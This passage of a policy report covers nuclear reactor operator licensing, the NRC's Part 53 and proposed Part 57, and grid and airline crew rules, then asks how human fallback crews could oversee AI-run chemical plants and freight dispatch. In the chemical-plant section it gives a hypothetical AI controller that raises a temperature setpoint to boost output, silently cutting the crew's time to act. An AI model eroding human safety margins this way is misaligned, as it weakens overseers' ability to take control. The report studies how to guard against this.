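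Work on the training began in October 2023. World Nuclear News' *Palisades training centre gains INPO accreditation* reports that more than 50 senior trainers, led by the reactor supplier Westinghouse, gave over 178,000 hours of instruction. The instruction covered maintenance, chemistry and other work as well as operations. If these are instructors' hours, they would cost about $18 million at the pay rate used above, and contractors probably charge more.

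The NRC reported on its inspection of the rebuilt simulator in March 2024. That year, 26 of the plant's former licensed operators completed requalification, according to Holtec. Requalifying them saved Holtec the time needed to train new operators.

Twelve new applicants took the NRC's examination in June 2025. Ten passed, and two failed the written part. Only one of the ten received a licence at once, because the NRC was waiting for more information about the other nine. The examiners found that the operators relied too much on senior operators for knowledge of the emergency procedures. More than half of the applicants got the same two questions on fundamentals wrong. A new training programme can evidently produce licensed operators in less than two years, but with some of the weaknesses that examiners have found elsewhere.

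That summer, Holtec said the ten graduates and the requalified operators were enough for a restart. Together they total up to 36 people, which is within the range used in the estimate. Another 18 trainees were due to take the examination in July 2026.

The plant itself took longer. Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) reports that repairs, including work on about 1,400 cracked steam generator tubes, have delayed the restart by a year. On 30 November 2026 the reactor was fueled but still in cold shutdown. At the average pay in the estimate, 36 operators cost about $7 million a year while the plant sells no electricity. They must also keep requalifying, and none of them has run this reactor at power since 2022.

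The NRC's work costs less. By March 2026 its inspectors had spent more than 5,400 hours at Palisades on all subjects, according to Nuclear News' *RIC session addresses reactor restarts* (2026). At $280 an hour, that comes to about $1.5 million.

### Starting again at Three Mile Island

Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, next to the reactor that melted in 1979, ran until September 2019. Its owner, Constellation, now calls it the Crane Clean Energy Center and plans to restart it in 2027. The federal government has lent $1 billion towards the project, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

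When the plant closed, the company stopped maintaining its simulator and used some of the parts for other purposes. According to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* (2026), engineers restoring the simulator had to match it to the plant as it was in January 2018, using photographs the simulator coordinator had taken of the control room. Their repair list included a module missing from the simulated protection system and a crash when they simulated a large pipe break.

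Two NRC inspectors reviewed the work between July and December 2025 and reported no violations. They could not finish comparing the simulator with the control room, because work on the simulator was much further along. The company had to write a new procedure for keeping the two alike until the restart. The plant had no approved operating procedures yet, so instructors ran trial scenarios with old procedures marked for training use only.

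It also had no licensed operators. Constellation was advertising for them at a starting rate of $66.01 an hour, or about $137,000 a year, 13% above the national average. Constellation (2025) said in February 2025 that it had hired more than 200 of the 600 employees it needed and had begun training operators. The company also had to restore its training programmes and have INPO accredit them again, according to NRC slides. The NRC approved a licensing examination for August 2026, almost two years after Constellation announced the restart (*Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center, Unit 1*, 2026).

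| | Palisades | Crane |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor closed | May 2022 | September 2019 |
| Work to restore the plant or its training began | October 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Former operators requalified | 26 | None licensed when inspectors visited in 2025 |
| NRC examination | June 2025 | August 2026 |
| Time from start of work to examination | 20 months | About 21 months |

Palisades and Crane took about the same time to reach an examination, although Crane had been closed for much longer. Most of the time before the examination went to training new operators, which a company cannot shorten much by spending more. The length of the closure seems to have mattered more for retaining operators who were already trained. After two years Palisades could still bring back 26 licensed operators, while Crane, after almost six, had to fill every licensed post again. Two plants are too few to show how long a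 plant can stay closed before it permanently loses its crew, but both had to begin training almost two years before they could have newly licensed operators.

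## When regulators let the human role shrink

A plant that has lost its licensed operators needs almost two years to train new ones, so a regulator cannot quickly undo a decision to require fewer of them. The NRC has begun to require fewer operators because some new reactors depend less on their crews. It first let one company plan for a much smaller crew. In 2026 it issued rules under which some plants may run with no individually licensed operators.

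### Twelve reactors and three operators

NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, designs small pressurized-water reactors that share a building. Operators would run up to 12 of these reactors, which NuScale calls modules, from one control room. The older staffing table covers only up to three reactors, so NuScale had to justify its own crew size.

NuScale's argument started with the design, in which water circulates through each module by natural convection, without pumps, and the module sits in a pool that absorbs its decay heat. NuScale says the modules can shut down and cool themselves without operators or outside power, which would leave the crew few urgent tasks in an accident.

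NuScale still had to show that a few people could keep track of 12 reactors. Its first plan called for six licensed operators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company wrote three simulator scenarios around the events with the heaviest workload, the greatest potential effect on safety and the highest risk. The scenarios included disturbances in several modules at once and accidents worse than the plant was designed for. Two crews went through all three separately over two weeks in August 2016, while licensed operators and human factors engineers watched. The NRC audited one of those weeks.

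Even if a crew had a one-in-ten chance of failing each run, there would be a 53% chance that all six runs succeeded. The scenarios were deliberately hard, which makes the test more convincing than six runs would otherwise be. But the simulator represented a plant that nobody had built, and no NuScale plant is running yet, so the crews could only show that they could manage the plant as its designers expected it to behave.

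In an NRC transcript, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that advises the agency, said many members were confused about "who does what" with six operators. Members who had visited NuScale in 2015 had seen things that were not in the design application. A separate report explained how the crew would work.

NuScale then proposed halving the crew. Its 2020 submission to the NRC set a minimum of two senior operators and one operator for up to 12 modules, with another senior operator on the plant floor during refuelling. That is one licensed person in the control room for every four reactors, compared with four people for a single reactor under the older rules. The plan also removed the shift technical advisor position and gave its duties to the supervisor and crew.

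An NRC staff paper lists NuScale's reasons for dropping the advisor: better control room displays, less reliance on operator actions, and the higher qualifications the industry introduced for shift managers and senior operators after Three Mile Island. The NRC had previously supported keeping the post, but it accepted the smaller crew in 2021 after the review described in its *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report*.

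The most persuasive of these reasons is the reduced reliance on operators, because a slow diagnosis does less harm if the reactor is cooling itself. Better qualifications are a weaker reason, because the Halden and American crews were experienced and still missed faint signals when they were busy. A supervisor who is also the advisor will be busiest when the crew most needs someone with time to think. The test results might settle the matter, but when NuScale submitted its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020), it asked the NRC to withhold the full version from the public.

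### The test in Part 53

NuScale's plan covers one design, but Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, lets any company argue for a smaller human role. The NRC announced Part 53 on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Companies can still apply under the older rules, which the NRC wrote for water-cooled reactors. Developers of other types therefore had to ask for exemptions from requirements that did not fit.

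Part 53 divides plants into two classes. At an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, people must act to limit at least some accidents, and the NRC licenses the operators individually. A self-reliant-mitigation facility needs no such action, and its operators work under a general licence that the rule grants to everyone who qualifies for the job.

A company cannot simply declare its plant self-reliant. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the NRC must find that the design meets five criteria when it approves the plant's operating licence. In the 2024 proposal for the rule, the NRC asked for the following:

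- The plant stays within the radiation limits for its design accidents without human action.
- It also meets the limits for the wider range of events in its risk analysis without human action.
- The design assigns no required safety function to a person.
- Those functions depend on physics, or on equipment that a plausible human mistake cannot disable.
- The plant has enough layers of protection without counting people as one of them.

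The fourth criterion is the most demanding. The emergency injection at Three Mile Island would have failed it because an operator cut the injection back after it had started automatically. A designer therefore has to show both that people aren't needed and that they can't do serious harm.

The test is also stricter than the time-margin test for credited manual actions. Suppose a reactor cools itself for three days and then needs someone to refill a tank. The refill would easily qualify as a credited manual action because the margin is days long, but the plant would not be self-reliant because its safety would still depend on a person.

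### Operators with their own licences

At an interaction-dependent plant, operators still train, take an examination, receive a personal licence and requalify. However, section 53.780 of the eCFR, *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, replaces many of the fixed requirements with programmes that the company designs and the NRC approves.

The company writes each licensing examination and sends it to the NRC for approval. The NRC may then give the examination itself or let the company do so. If the company gives it, the NRC can send an observer, and it reviews the graded papers before deciding on the licence. An applicant could therefore become an operator without an NRC examiner testing her at the simulator, which would remove the most valuable part of individual licensing.

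Requalification programmes may still last no more than 24 months, but the law would require less frequent testing. The older rule requires an operating test every year, whereas Section 53.780 requires a complete examination at least every 24 months, so a company could propose testing its crews half as often. The NRC could refuse to approve that, and would have good reason to if the plant relies on its crews to diagnose faults, because people quickly lose the ability to diagnose unfamiliar ones.

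The requirement to work a fixed number of shifts per quarter is also dropped. Instead, the company must have an approved programme that keeps operators familiar with their duties and the state of the plant, including steps for anyone who falls behind. This could improve on the old rule, which counts only hours, but it could also lead to less time on shift if the NRC accepts a weak programme.

The new rule is stricter in two respects. An operator who fails the examination must stop licensed work until she completes any necessary retraining and passes a retest, whereas the older rule requires this only if the NRC demands it. A simulator used for training or examinations must also model the plant's latest fuel load. The older guidance lets a company requalify its operators on any fuel load the plant has used.

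### Operators under a general licence

A generally licensed reactor operator may work the reactor's controls without applying to the NRC for an individual licence. Her employer decides whether she is qualified. This is close to the British arrangement, except that the NRC must approve the training and examination programmes before the company uses them.

Section 53.815 of the eCFR, *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, still imposes substantial duties. The company must analyse the job, base its training on that analysis and revise the training when the plant or its procedures change. Operators must practise with the controls, pass an initial examination and later requalify. Anyone who fails requalification must stop work until they pass a retest. The company must keep operators' examination papers and grades for as long as they work at the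 plant, and give the NRC the chance to watch examinations.

The rule sets no maximum interval between requalification examinations, only an "appropriate periodicity" that the company specifies in its programme. The company does not have to send each examination to the NRC beforehand, and it may waive part or all of an examination if its approved programme allows it. At the other class of plant, only the NRC can grant such waivers.

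A self-reliant plant does not necessarily need a simulator either, because operators are allowed to practise on the reactor. Any simulator a company does use must meet much the same accuracy standards as those at other plants. Training on the reactor is cheaper, but instructors cannot safely stage a pipe break or a fire there. These operators may therefore know the plant's ordinary behaviour well but never have practised for an emergency. The rule allows this risk because, in theory, their actions in an emergency will make little difference.

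The table compares the older rules with the two classes under Part 53.

| | Older rules (Parts 50 and 55) | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies the operator | NRC, individually | NRC, individually | Company, under a general licence |
| Crew size | Fixed table, or an exemption | Based on an analysis of the plant | Based on an analysis of the plant |
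| Initial examination | NRC approves it and gives the operating test | NRC approves it; NRC or company gives it | Company gives it under an approved programme |
| Requalification testing | Operating test yearly; written examination every two years | Complete examination at least every 24 months | Interval set in the approved programme |
| Staying in practice | Minimum shifts each quarter | Approved programme | Company programme |
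| Who may waive an initial examination | NRC | NRC | Company, within its approved programme |
| Simulator | Plant-referenced or NRC-approved | Must meet the rule's standard for accuracy | Optional; same standard if used |
| Automatic load following | Prohibited | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |

These duties last until the plant shuts down permanently and the fuel leaves the reactor. According to the eCFR, a "certified fuel handler", who needs no operator's licence, can then be responsible for safe storage and emergency response. Staffing requirements loosen as the hazard falls, and the same reasoning underlies the self-reliant class.

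### Custom crews and automatic load following

In an early draft, the NRC said it would replace the fixed staffing numbers with performance-based requirements because new technology might change what people do to prevent and limit accidents. A company now has to work out which jobs people will do at its plant and show that the proposed crew can do them. NuScale did much the same, but had to do it as an exception to the older table of fixed staffing numbers.

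This method lets a simple plant use a small crew and could require a larger one at a complicated plant. It also gives the NRC more to judge, because an inspector has to understand the plant to check a staffing analysis, rather than just count people against a fixed table.

Part 53 also ends the ban on automatic load following. A reactor may change its power in response to a signal from a grid operator or a factory, without approval from anyone in the control room. The plant must have a way to block unsafe demands. According to the eCFR, this can be a protection system set to act earlier than the safety analysis requires, an automated control system, or an operator.

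The company needs only one of the three. Suppose a reactor is at 60% power and its fuel can tolerate an increase of 2% a minute. The grid requires full power in five minutes, which would mean an increase of 8% a minute. An automated control system could limit the increase to 2% a minute and reach full power after 20 minutes, without anyone making a decision. Actions that indirectly change the power ordinarily require an operator's consent, but this requirement does not apply during load following because it would defeat the purpose.

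The safeguard protects the reactor from dangerous requests but does not ensure that requests are genuine, so a false or hostile signal could still make the plant raise and lower its power all day within those limits.

### The microreactor proposal

Some developers want to reduce the human role further in microreactors, which produce at most a few tens of megawatts. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) lists data centres, the military, disaster relief and places without a grid as intended users. Many of these sites could not easily house six crews, and a microreactor would produce too little power to pay for them.

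The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May 2026, would create a separate Part 57 for such plants. As the title indicates, a larger reactor could also qualify if its risk were low enough. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a law firm's summary, names six attributes that would help to decide whether a design belongs there:

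| Attribute | What the design should do, through its own features where possible |
|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Control the reactor's power and shut it down |
| Heat removal | Carry away heat, including decay heat |
| Fission product retention | Keep radioactive material inside |
| Shielding | Protect workers and the public from radiation |
| Effluent control | Limit radioactive releases |
| Security by design | Make an attack harder or less harmful |

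A company could apply at the same time to build and to operate a reactor, with a final design and complete operating programmes, and the NRC would conduct one comprehensive safety review. That would suit identical reactors from a factory. The NRC would also judge the operators' training before anyone had run the first reactor.

Part 57 is still a proposed rule. Comments closed on 15 June, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the planned date for a final rule. In Executive Order 14300, the president instructed the NRC to speed up licensing.

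### Remote and autonomous operation

A reactor is remotely operated if the person in charge controls it from somewhere else through a communications link. It is autonomous if it runs without a person making the routine decisions. The two often go together, but they add different risks. With remote operation, the operator can lose the link to a reactor that is working normally. With autonomy, the control system can respond wrongly to a situation even when every link works.

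The NRC's drafts of Part 53 left room for remote operation at self-reliant plants. They required the operator to be able to see the plant's data, shut down the reactor at once "from their location" and send people to the site, but did not require that location to be a control room beside the reactor. A company would still need the NRC's approval for its own arrangement, including what the reactor does when the remote link fails.

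The obvious response to a failed link is to shut down the reactor, which should be safe at a self-reliant plant. It would be less satisfactory for a hospital or military base that depends on the plant's electricity. The NRC's test is whether the reactor can reach a safe state without people, so a plant can pass even if nobody nearby could restore the supply.

### What machine learning may do

The NRC has no separate licensing rule for machine learning in a control room. Its 2023 strategic plan for artificial intelligence (AI) ranked possible uses by how much they leave to the machine, from giving people information to making decisions with no human involved. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published advisory principles for AI in nuclear plants, which did not authorise any particular use.

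Most of the uses that companies have made public are near the bottom of that ranking. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, has used generative AI to search the plant's documents, and other plants have used machine learning to sort maintenance reports or spot equipment that is wearing out. A person decides what to do with the result. The NRC does not appear to have approved a learning system to control or protect a power reactor.

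The NRC's ordinary requirements for digital equipment would apply to such a system, and some would be hard to meet. Nobody can test a large neural network completely, so the company would probably have to assume that the network could fail and provide an independent backup. At an existing plant, the company would also need manual controls that do not depend on the network, unless the NRC accepted another arrangement.

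Learning systems may first be used to control reactors in load following. The rule allows an "automated control system" without specifying how it must work. A company could propose a learning system to choose the most economical power level and a simpler system to enforce the limits. The NRC could then concentrate on the simpler system, although frequent power changes can wear out equipment even when they stay within the limits.

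### Flexibility for existing plants

Part 53 and Part 57 are mainly for new reactors, but a proposal the NRC announced in September 2026 would also apply to plants already running. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists a plan to "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" among the main changes. It gives no details, so we can't predict from it that there would be fewer operators or easier examinations. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) shows that the NRC planned to amend Part 55, the operator licensing rule, as part of this package.

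The proposal, under docket NRC-2025-1138, would also change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. Depending on the final wording, this could matter to operators as much as the licensing change. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had to require new training, procedures and displays at plants it had already licensed.

Comments were due by 9 November 2026, according to PRIA, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule. Until then, existing operators remain under the current Part 55.

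### Why a smaller role may be safer

The best argument for the change is that small reactors produce little decay heat after shutdown. A reactor that generates five megawatts of electricity produces about 15 megawatts of heat at full power, assuming it turns a third of its heat into electricity. A day after shutdown, it produces about 150 kilowatts of heat, enough to boil a quarter of a tonne of water an hour. A reactor the size of Palisades would produce enough to boil about 39 tonnes an hour. The small reactor also has more surface for each unit of heat, so its walls may pass the heat to the surrounding air or ground without pumps.

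If physical processes keep the reactor safe as designed, an operator has little to add during an accident and may make it worse, as operators did at Three Mile Island. Every extra control also needs a switch, a procedure and training, and each of these can contain a mistake.

Cost is the other part of the argument. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, says in *Part 53* that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main cause of cost and complexity at small ones. It calls the generally licensed operator a significant improvement. A conventional crew would add more than $250 per megawatt-hour at a five-megawatt reactor. If that crew doesn't make the reactor safer, the requirement may only keep a low-risk reactor from replacing a diesel generator.

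NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says Part 53 will let new reactors move faster from concept to construction while keeping safety at the forefront. His agency can point out that it must find a design self-reliant before a plant can operate without individually licensed operators.

### Why the NRC may be moving too soon

That reply depends on whether the NRC can make the finding correctly. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that developers had not demonstrated many of their safety claims for reactors not cooled by water, and that the NRC should require prototype tests before licensing commercial plants. Passive equipment can also fail in unexpected ways. The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi could work without pumps, but its valves were closed when the crew needed it.

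A defender of Part 53 could point out that the condenser would probably have failed the new test, since either operators or a loss of power could disable it. But engineers learned much of this from the accident, and a new design may have a similar weakness that nobody has noticed. People are most useful against failures the designers missed, which a safety analysis cannot include.

A reactor that tolerates every plausible mistake may still be vulnerable to sabotage by somebody who understands it. A remote link gives an attacker another way in, and with fewer people on site, an intruder is more likely to go unnoticed. Designers can reduce the danger by keeping the shutdown system off the network and putting the fuel underground. The NRC has separate security rules, but it is rewriting those too, and in June it proposed replacing detailed requirements with performance-based ones (NRC, 2026).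 Its judgements about the safety and security of unattended plants may therefore both be new at the same time.

Bradley Crowell, one of the regulator's commissioners, is worried about its capacity. At a congressional hearing in May, he said the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that attrition is above normal and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 14 rules under the executive order to be completed in the first three months of 2027.

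The independent check is also changing. In November 2026 the NRC finalised a rule affecting the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). The committee's members could not tell how NuScale's six operators would divide their work.

The NRC says it still reviews applications independently, and it repeated that promise when it let companies reuse test data from other federal agencies. Crowell is concerned about who will do the reviewing. Part 53 saves examiners' time at each plant, but it replaces fixed numbers with judgements about physics, staffing and training programmes. Experienced staff can make those judgements better, and a mistake could affect every reactor built to the same design.

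The case for fewer people is good where the reactor produces little heat and its cooling has been tested on a real reactor, but much weaker for the first plant of a design. The NRC could require that first plant to start with individually licensed operators and undergo a controlled test in which its power and cooling are cut off. It would drop the requirement for individual licences only after the reactor had behaved as predicted. The crew would be expensive for a five-megawatt plant, but a developer that plans to sell dozens could spread the cost across them.

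## Applying the model to AI-run industrial and economic functions

A regulator can test a new reactor by cutting off its power and cooling, because everyone agrees beforehand on how the reactor should respond. Most functions that a company might hand to AI have no agreed correct response, so it helps to examine what the nuclear regime depends on before copying it.

### Eight conditions

| Condition | How a large nuclear plant meets it |
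|---|---|
| A known safe state | The chain reaction has stopped and the decay heat has somewhere to go |
| Enough time margin | Automation covers the first minutes, and crews show on the simulator that they can do the rest in time |
| A validated simulator | Engineers compare it with records from the real plant |
| Controls independent of the automation | The crew has displays and switches that still work when the digital protection system fails |
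| A task people can do at the needed scale | A handful of people can run one reactor |
| A regulator with power over people and plant | The NRC can suspend an operator and order a shutdown |
| Revenue that pays for idle skill | Keeping people able to take over costs about a dollar per megawatt-hour |
| Automation that does not work against its operators | A protection system can fail, but it has no goal that a person could obstruct |

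A company can buy a simulator and independent controls, and a legislature can create a regulator. The safe state, the time margin and the scale of the task depend mostly on the function itself, but a designer can improve them, for example by automating the fastest step so that people have more time for the next one.

Nuclear regulators never had to establish the last condition. Their rules guard against equipment that breaks or contains a design mistake.

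### Grid operators

The operators of North America's high-voltage grid work under a lighter version of the nuclear regime. They keep generation equal to demand and prevent lines from overloading, while software measures the grid every few seconds and automatically adjusts many generators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the operators' training standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) explains how the current training standard came about.

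A blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working, and the operators did not realise for more than an hour. According to FERC, a task force of the two governments later urged NERC to have grid operators, their supervisors and IT support staff trained to "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". People overseeing an AI-run function would need similar training.

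NERC kept individual certification, which operators earn by passing a NERC examination and renew through continuing education. In a 2010 order, FERC described a standard requiring each reliability coordinator, a control centre that oversees a whole region, to have certified operators on duty at all hours.

Grid operators, however, do not face the repeated tests that reactor operators do. Under NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, which also applies in British Columbia, a company lists the tasks that affect the grid's reliability, reviews the list each year and trains its operators on it. It must verify that each operator can perform each assigned task "at least once". If a task changes, the company has six months to check everyone again. An operator whose tasks never change could work for 20 years after a single check.

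The standard requires emergency simulation training only at companies that control equipment with certain critical limits, or that have protection systems or operating guides for dealing with breaches of those limits. Exceeding one of these limits could make a failure spread across the grid. The training can use any technology that reproduces the grid's behaviour, so it doesn't have to copy the operator's own control room.

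Until the 2014 revision, operators also had to receive at least 32 hours of emergency training a year. NERC argued that a fixed minimum did not reflect a company's circumstances or the risk it posed to the grid, and conflicted with the systems approach to training. The argument is reasonable, but the minimum was the easiest requirement for an outsider to check. A company can now use trainee feedback or an internal audit as evidence that it evaluated its programme.

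The 2014 standard also left out the people who maintain the control room's software. By May 2013, a NERC group had found only two events in which a company lost this software and lack of training played a part. FERC accepted the omission but told NERC to reconsider it if later events suggested these people should be included. The low count is a weak reason to leave them out, given how the 2003 blackout began. With an AI controller, they may also be the first to notice that something is wrong.

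PJM, which runs the grid in a group of mostly eastern states, wanted the industry to accredit whole training programmes instead of keeping records on each operator. FERC replied that accreditation could count only if it met every requirement of the standard. The NRC had earlier tried to rely on INPO's accreditation and lost in court.

### Airline pilots

Airlines kept much more of the testing. The American rule, as copied in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, requires a captain to pass a proficiency check every 12 months in the type of aircraft she flies. She must also have passed another check or completed an approved simulator course within the previous six months. A related rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires recurrent flight training but lets a proficiency check replace it, so some of a pilot's practice may consist of tests.

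"Requalification" has a narrower meaning in aviation than it does for reactor operators, who are always in a requalification programme. The eCFR defines it as training for crew members who have become unqualified because they missed their recurrent training or a check.

Pilots also have an advantage over reactor operators, because they can practise manual control at work. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022), pilots must be able to fly an entire flight by hand. On average they fly by hand only a small part of the time, usually at takeoff and landing. The agency's analysis of accidents and incidents identified fading manual skills as a weakness, and errors in unusual situations tended to come more from poor thinking than from poor handling. Casner's study of airline pilots found much the same.

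The guidance therefore asks airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights when weather, traffic and fatigue allow. Pilots should practise with different parts of the automation switched off, such as the automatic throttle or the display that shows where to steer. Long-haul crews need particular attention, because relief pilots may seldom take off or land.

The FAA also warns that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's real skill. It suggests unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual aids or directions from air traffic control. Nuclear examiners have the same problem with scenarios that crews recognise.

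Airlines must train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable speed reading. The advice about ordinary flights is not binding. An FAA team reported problems between crews and automation in 1996, and a joint working group updated the findings in 2013, but the advice was not issued until 2022. The FAA lists it as active.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also had researchers examine "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. The researchers held workshops, surveyed pilots and ran simulator experiments. They concluded that with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at work.

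Their concerns were more about the pilot than the aircraft. A lone pilot may fall ill, become drowsy or need the toilet, and has no colleague to cross-check her actions. If she calls for help, the resting pilot may be slow and confused for some time after waking, an effect known as sleep inertia.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop equipment that monitors pilots and reduces their workload, and to prove its value in cockpits that still have two pilots. It would consider a smaller crew only after that. This is a better order than NuScale's, in which the NRC accepted a three-person crew for a plant that nobody had yet run. A company introducing AI could follow EASA's order by running the AI with a full crew first and cutting posts after it has evidence of the AI's value.

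| | Reactor operators (older NRC rules) | Grid operators | Airline captains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal qualification | Licence for a named plant | NERC certificate | Licence, with a rating for the aircraft type |
| Repeated test | Operating test every year | None; each task verified at least once | Check every year, plus a check or simulator course within six months |
| Simulator | Copy of the operators' own plant | Any realistic simulation, for some companies | Copy of the aircraft type |
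| Manual practice at work | Limited | Not specified | Encouraged |
| Fixed practice quota | Minimum shifts each quarter | Dropped in 2014 | FAA advises against one for manual flying |

The FAA opposes quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. Part 53 also drops the NRC's minimum number of shifts. Regulators keep taking this position because nobody has measured how much practice is enough. Without a quota, though, a company that wants to save money can keep cutting practice a little at a time, so a demanding test becomes more important.

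### A chemical plant with an AI controller

A hypothetical plant makes a chemical in a large heated vessel. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water carries away. An AI controller revises 60 settings every five minutes, or 720 an hour. Simple controllers underneath it hold each temperature, flow and pressure at its current setting.

If the AI fails, people can leave most settings alone and accept less output, rather than make 720 decisions an hour. If they make 30 changes an hour and each takes two minutes, that is an hour of work, which two operators can share and still spend half their time watching the plant.

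Each shift needs three people, including a supervisor. If each person has five weeks of leave and 80 hours of training and tests a year, 1,800 hours remain for shifts. Covering all 8,760 hours of the year then takes 4.9 crews, rounded up to five. The plant therefore needs 15 people and 1,200 hours of training and tests a year, which is manageable for a company that probably employs most of these people already.

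The crew could also practise on the real plant by switching off the AI for one shift in 20. Each person would get about 11 such shifts a year. If the AI raises output by 5%, the plant would lose 0.25% of its output to practice.

Time is harder to find. Suppose the cooling fails when the vessel is at 80°C, the temperature starts to rise by 1°C a minute, and the vessel is in danger at 120°C. At a constant rate the crew would have 40 minutes. But as a rule of thumb, reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C, so the heating speeds up as well. The time available is then

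(10 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻⁴) ≈ 13.5 minutes.

The first 10 degrees take about seven minutes and the last 10 take less than one. The vessel heats faster as time passes, whereas a reactor that has been shut down produces less heat over time.

If crews need ten minutes to notice, diagnose and stop the reaction, and their worst plausible mistake adds another five, 13.5 minutes is too short. The company would have to install an automatic trip, separate from the AI, that stops the reaction when cooling is lost. The crew could still handle slower problems, such as a frozen AI whose last settings remain safe for an hour.

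The AI can also shorten the time the crew has to respond without causing any fault. Suppose it learns that the plant makes more product at 95°C and raises the temperature setting to match. No alarm sounds, because 95°C is well below 120°C, but a loss of cooling would now leave the crew only about four minutes to act. Any setting that the timing analysis relies on must therefore have a limit that the AI cannot change.

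The plant's simulator would need to replicate the AI as well as the vessel. Nuclear plants change mostly during refuelling shutdowns, but a software supplier may update an AI model every few weeks. Crews could easily end up practising with a version that behaves differently from the one in use at the plant, which would be a new source of negative training.

### Freight dispatch at 12,000 decisions an hour

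A second hypothetical company has 6,000 trucks. Its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) assign loads, change routes, book loading docks and agree on prices with other companies' agents. They make two decisions per truck per hour, or 12,000 an hour across the fleet.

A human dispatcher needs about three minutes for each decision, so one who is busy three-quarters of the time makes 15 an hour. As in the chemical plant, people can run the system more simply than the AI does, in this case by making one decision per truck every two hours. The company can also keep only essential freight moving, such as medicines and food for hospitals, which is assumed to need a tenth of the trucks.

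| Service without AI | Decisions an hour | Dispatchers on duty | People in five crews | Practice hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trucks, planned as closely as the AI does | 12,000 | 800 | 4,000 | 320,000 |
| All trucks, with simpler plans | 3,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Essential freight only | 300 | 20 | 100 | 8,000 |

No company would keep 4,000 spare dispatchers, and few would keep 1,000, but a company could keep 100. A human fallback for a function of this size can therefore cover only part of the service, and somebody has to decide beforehand which part. If the company decides alone, it may protect its best-paying customers instead of hospitals.

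Stopping the agents may be a good first move, but it does not put the system in a safe state. Trucks can finish their trips and park, which harms nobody for a few hours. By the next day, food may have spoiled and a pharmacy may have run out of insulin. Grid operators face a similar choice when they disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

The time the crew has to take over depends on how far ahead drivers get their instructions. If each driver always has two hours of work assigned, the crew has two hours before the first truck stands idle. Agents that replan constantly might assign only 15 minutes of work at a time. As with the vessel's temperature, automation can make normal service more efficient while leaving people less time to take over.

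The crew also needs to know where every truck is, what it carries and what the company has promised. If only the agents hold that information, a dispatcher may need five minutes per decision instead of three, because of the time spent telephoning a driver or customer. Twenty dispatchers working without a break could then make 240 decisions an hour when they need to make 300, and the backlog would grow by 60 an hour. With a separate, up-to-date copy of the records, they could make 400.

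The company could build a fairly good simulator by replaying recorded days of orders and traffic, but the recordings would not show how other companies' agents respond when 6,000 trucks suddenly stop accepting work. If several freight companies use the same AI model, a single defect could stop all of them at once, so a company should not plan on borrowing trucks or dispatchers from a competitor.

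At an assumed $90,000 each, the 100 people cost $9 million a year. If each truck brings in $250,000 a year, that is 0.6% of sales, but it is a fifth of profit if the company keeps 3% of sales as profit. The dispatchers could do other useful work between drills. A competitor without a fallback could still charge less, so this company is unlikely to keep one for long unless every company is required to.

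Payments have a larger volume but an easier fallback. Suppose a system handles a million payments an hour, and its agents hold back 5,000 of them each hour for closer review. Older, rule-based software could process the rest without AI. Reviewing all 5,000 at 15 an hour per person would take 334 people on duty, but reviewing only the most urgent tenth would take 34. A safe state is harder to define, because holding every doubtful payment would leave some people without their wages, while releasing them all would send some money to thieves, and it may never be recovered. A company would need to limit both the value of the payments it releases and how long it can hold a payment.

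### Where the two cases pass and fail

| Condition | Chemical plant | Freight dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Passes: reaction stopped, vessel cool | Passes for a few hours only |
| Time margin | Passes for slow faults; fast ones need an automatic trip | Passes if drivers hold enough instructions |
| Simulator | Mostly passes, if it includes the current AI | Passes for ordinary days; weak for a mass stoppage |
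| Independent controls | Passes if the company wires them separately | Fails unless records and access controls are separate |
| Scale | Passes at reduced output | Passes only for essential freight |
| Regulator | Partly | Fails |
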